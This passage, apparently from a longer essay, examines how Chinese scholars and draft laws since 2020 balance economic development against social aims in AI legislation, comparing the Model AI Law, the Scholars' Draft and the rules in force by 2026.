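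Yao warns about laws that become models for other countries, using the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as an example. Many countries spent three or four years revising their own laws to copy it, and by the time they finished, Yao observes, Europeans had begun to doubt parts of the original. Yao also links the GDPR to Europe's decline in the digital economy, which is less convincing because American platforms dominated Europe well before the law. But the point about timing holds regardless. If AI law leads the rest of technology law, other legislators will copy its errors along with its aims, and may still be enforcing those errors after the first country has corrected them.

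## How Chinese scholars and draft laws have used the idea since 2020

Little evidence connects later Chinese work on AI law to Long's article. Open web searches turned up no citations of it and no later text in which Long applies the paradigm to generative AI. Citations may well exist, because many Chinese law journals are in subscription databases that such searches cover poorly.

Two later articles on the same question do not cite Long's. Wang Yi's survey of the dispute over how China should legislate has about forty footnotes, going back to a 2018 article by Ma Changshan on the social risks of AI. Sun Xiaoxia's article has eight notes, mostly to philosophers and computer scientists and none to legal scholars, so the omission of Long means very little.

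More surprisingly, none of the seven short contributions to the 2024 forum on AI law in the social science journal of Beihang, Long's own university, names Long. Zhao Jingwu of Beihang's law school co-wrote one of them. Yang Jianjun, of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, comes close to Long's idea by observing that AI has both technical and social attributes, but credits nobody for it.

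Such resemblances probably owe more to a shared official source than to borrowing. Yang quotes the State Council's 2017 plan, which combined growth with restraint. Han Xuzhi, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, quotes the same plan and an April 2023 Politburo meeting that called for both an innovative environment and attention to risk. By then Chinese policy usually paired the aims of "development and security", so a scholar could get the idea of a law with two purposes from government documents alone.

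That pair differs slightly from Long's. The Chinese word for security, 安全, also means safety, and Yang uses it to cover national security, reliable systems and private data. Long's social aim also includes social norms and human value. For example, if a taxi driver loses work to a machine, that is a social problem but hardly a security problem. None of the seven contributions discusses workers who lose their jobs to AI.

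### The opposite complaint

Long objected that lawmakers cared too much about growth. In the forum, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at Beihang, make nearly the opposite complaint about legal scholars, who they say often overlook that the first purpose of an AI law is to promote innovation. They argue that risk prevention has become something like the standard paradigm of AI legal research and promotes innovation only indirectly. Zhao also makes this point in *On the Multidimensional Regulatory System of AI Law*.

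Zhao and Zhou Ruijue would let the market lead, but describe three situations in which it fails. A company without serious rivals has little reason to improve its product. A company with a huge user base may release a second-rate product compatible with its main one, and so take resources from smaller competitors. The first companies to use a public good may block later ones from using it. When the market fails, they argue, the state should step in to secure the supply of algorithms, computing power and data. They draw three principles from this, one each on safety, economic benefit and infrastructure.

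The two complaints are compatible. Long was writing about science and technology statutes, and at a time when China had almost no rules made for AI. By the time of the forum, it had several. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from 2022, and on synthetic media and generative AI, both from 2023. All three consist largely of duties and restrictions, so a lawyer looking at AI rules in 2024 could reasonably think that restraint had received most of the attention.

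The charge that scholars have forgotten about industry is harder to accept, and the forum itself contains evidence against it. Zhang Linghan quotes Premier Li Qiang's remark that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and wants a chapter of the law devoted to promoting development. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, asks for tax relief, looser copyright limits on training data and lighter duties for small companies. Cheng reports that Chinese developers train their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets because good domestic data is hard to assemble.

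Zhou Hanhua argues in *A Roadmap for AI Legislation in China* that Chinese legislation has treated AI both as information content to control and as technology and industry to develop. Zhou objects to the first approach because it places a new productive force under the management of the "superstructure", the Marxist term for the law, politics and ideas that rest on an economic base. Zhou would treat AI as frontier technology and a productive force, with safety and development as basic principles.

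In one respect this returns to the language of the 2007 Progress Law, which called science and technology the primary productive force. But Zhou's distinction also raises a problem for Long, whose abstract treats "social" as a single side of the law. Rules on what a chatbot may tell the public serve order as officials define it, but they do little for a job applicant whom a program rejects without giving a reason. A legislature could therefore impose social duties on AI companies and still neglect human value.

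### Other ways to arrange the aims

The article closest to Long's in form is *The Basic Path of AI Legislation*, by Lin Huanmin of the Central University of Finance and Economics. Lin also wants a law with two sides, but divides it by activity, whereas Long divides it by purpose. Lin argues that the law should be both a technology law and a law of applications, because AI is a specialised technology that also gives new powers to other activities, such as lending or medicine.

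The two divisions don't line up, because Lin's technology side includes both a social aim, research ethics, and an economic one, removing barriers. The applications side responds to what Lin calls functional alienation, meaning changes in how an activity works once AI enters it. Lin thinks the ranking of values differs between settings, so the statute should set out general rights and duties and leave room to apply them differently. This offers an answer to the question of priority, which Long's abstract leaves open, but it also leaves most of the difficult choices to regulators and courts.

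Lin is sceptical of laws built on grades of risk, because officials find risks hard to assess and classify, and because such laws allow damage to happen. Sun shares the doubt about risk lists. To match a system's power and intelligence to its task, Sun instead sorts tasks into four groups:

- In courts and schools, human judgement comes before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and military use, a system must meet strict standards for both its abilities and its judgement.
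- In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and proper procedure come before efficiency.
- In media and manufacturing, efficiency may come first, so long as companies respect copyright, truthfulness and the protection of workers.

Sun's proposal goes further than any other here towards ranking the aims. A legislature could adopt Long's dual structure and use Sun's groups to decide, field by field, which aim weighs more. The driverless taxi company would have to meet a strict safety standard, while the factory that builds its cars could put efficiency first. But some uses would be hard to assign to one group. An insurer that uses AI to assess medical claims works in both finance and medicine, and a news feed can affect public affairs as much as a government office does.

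Measuring intelligence is a bigger problem. Sun suggests testing whether a system can reason, explain itself, apply what it has learned in a new field and correct its own mistakes, but concedes that scholars cannot yet say how much of this is enough. Sun also describes AI as strong in execution and weak in understanding, which fits the best models of late 2026 less well than earlier ones. The ranking of fields does not depend on that description, since a court may want a human judge even if the machine reasons well.

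Wang's argument for making trust the law's purpose is economic. Companies that fear data leaks spend heavily on isolating their data, leaving less for training. Users who fear discrimination hesitate to adopt new services. Regulators who trust nobody insist on approving products in advance. If Wang is right, protecting people usually helps industry, so Long's two aims conflict less often than their separate names suggest.

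This is plausible when the people at risk are also the customers. It works less well for pedestrians whom the taxis film, because the company loses no fares when they distrust it. Wang's draft purpose clause also brings back the older aims. It begins with a trustworthy order for the use of AI, then adds a social aim, the protection of lawful rights, and an economic one, the healthy development of the technology.

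Wang proposes that regulators measure trust through surveys, complaints and outside assessments, and supervise highly trusted companies less closely. Technical safety would remain part of the assessment. But people can trust a dangerous product, and a well-known company could earn lighter supervision partly through its reputation. Trust is therefore a useful purpose for the law only if the law ties it to evidence that the system deserves it.

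### The two drafts sorted by aim

Scholars have also written two complete drafts of an AI law, neither of which has official standing. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the first, the Model AI Law. The title page of version 1.0, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), lists a research group on AI ethics review, so the project had a social concern early on. Zhou Hui, of the Academy's law institute, outlined version 2.0 chapter by chapter in the Beihang forum. Seven universities jointly prepared the second, the Scholars' Draft, which Zhang Linghan described in the same forum.

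Neither group of drafters used Long's categories. The table applies them to the outlines that Zhou Hui and Zhang gave, and some placements are debatable.

| Aim | Model AI Law 2.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly economic | Chapter 2, on infrastructure, talent, innovation and special AI zones | The chapter on promotion, covering computing power, algorithms and data |
| Mainly social | Chapter 3, on licensing and filing; chapter 4, on the duties of developers and providers | The chapter on individual rights; extra duties for "critical AI"; the chapter on special uses |
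| Both | Chapter 1, on principles; chapter 5, on the regulator and other governance; chapter 6, on liability | Principles, supervision and liability |

By this count both drafts have the dual structure, and both give more of their headings to the social side. The headings understate the economic aim, which also appears inside the social chapters, mostly as exemptions. Under the Model AI Law, a developer or provider whose activity is on a "negative list" needs a licence in advance. A service off the list only has to register, and only once it has enough users. Pure research and development off the list requires neither a licence nor registration. The Scholars' Draft exempts scientific research and free open-source AI, and a company that complies with its duties may escape administrative and criminal liability. Zhang does not extend this protection to civil claims, so an injured person could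 presumably still sue.

Chapter 2 of the Model AI Law, on growth, also mixes economic and social aims. It would reduce developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. This would favour industry at the expense of a social aim. But the same draft would also use an economic tool for a social purpose, by offering tax credits to companies that invest in safety.

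*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* contrasts a centralised, precautionary Model AI Law with a flexible, tiered Scholars' Draft that promotes innovation. Its description of the Model AI Law fits the licensing system and the single AI regulator. It fits the rest of version 2.0 less well, since Zhou Hui presents the negative list itself as a way to spare most companies the cost of review. Both drafts have tiers and reserve their heaviest duties for a limited class of systems.

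Human value, which Long's abstract raises as a concern, has its clearest counterpart in the Scholars' Draft, in provisions that citizens could invoke. The draft's definition of critical AI includes systems that greatly affect a person's life, liberty or dignity, systems used in critical infrastructure, and foundation models above a certain level of ability. Individuals would have rights to equality, privacy, information and refusal, and developers would have to build special functions for people who struggle with digital services. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, lists nine special uses in the draft, including courts, medicine, news, biometrics and self-driving cars.

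Neither outline contains a general rule for conflicts between the two aims. Zhou Hui writes that good development should promote security and that good security should protect development, which assumes that the two aims don't conflict. Zhang comes closer to a rule. The Scholars' Draft puts ethics review first among its principles, and Zhang argues that no innovation should sacrifice individual rights. Taken literally, Zhang's argument would put the social aim first whenever a right is at stake. Yet Zhang also wants lighter duties for providers and some tolerance for their mistakes, because China is still catching up with the leaders.

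In practice the drafters settle many conflicts in advance by deciding which systems fall into the strict class. Safety carries more weight for those systems, and industry has more freedom with the rest. This resembles a safety floor, but the protection it gives depends on how well systems are classified. For example, thirty large employers might use a hiring program to screen half a million applicants. If the Model AI Law's threshold counts only the employers as users, and the program is not on the negative list, its provider would not even have to register.

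### Chinese legislation in 2026

In mid-2026 China still had no general AI law, and the government had published no official draft, according to Legal 500. Zheng recalls that the State Council's legislative plan of June 2023 had included submitting an AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The Congress then included "AI legislation" in its own work plans for 2025 and 2026. That is a looser commitment, because the term can also mean a series of narrower rules, as Zheng points out in the forum.

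China has mostly produced narrower rules. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules in force since July 2026 cover AI companions, meaning services that imitate a human personality or offer continuing emotional contact. Providers must make clear that the companion is an AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect minors. These duties come closer to Long's human value than most earlier Chinese rules on AI, because they protect people's feelings and relationships as well as their data.

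One national statute, the Cybersecurity Law, now combines the two aims. A 2025 amendment added an article directing the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. The article does not rank the two aims or impose detailed duties on companies.

The agencies divide the work along similar lines. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote most of the AI rules and enforces them, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry. This keeps promoting the technology partly separate from dealing with its consequences, whereas the US Congress once gave a single agency both jobs for nuclear power. But the ministry has begun to do both, as one of the issuers of the AI ethics review rules that took effect in March 2026. Under these rules, most organisations review their own projects through an internal committee, and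 outside experts may have to examine riskier ones, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings.

In ethics review, the social aim entered general technology law first and reached AI later. Long had proposed the opposite order, hoping that AI law would lead the rest of technology law. The legislature revised the Science and Technology Progress Law in 2021 to provide for a national ethics commission and to require research institutions, universities and companies to take responsibility for ethics. The scandal over the gene-edited babies announced in China in 2018 probably did more to bring about these changes than AI did. General rules on ethics review followed in 2023, and the AI version came after them.
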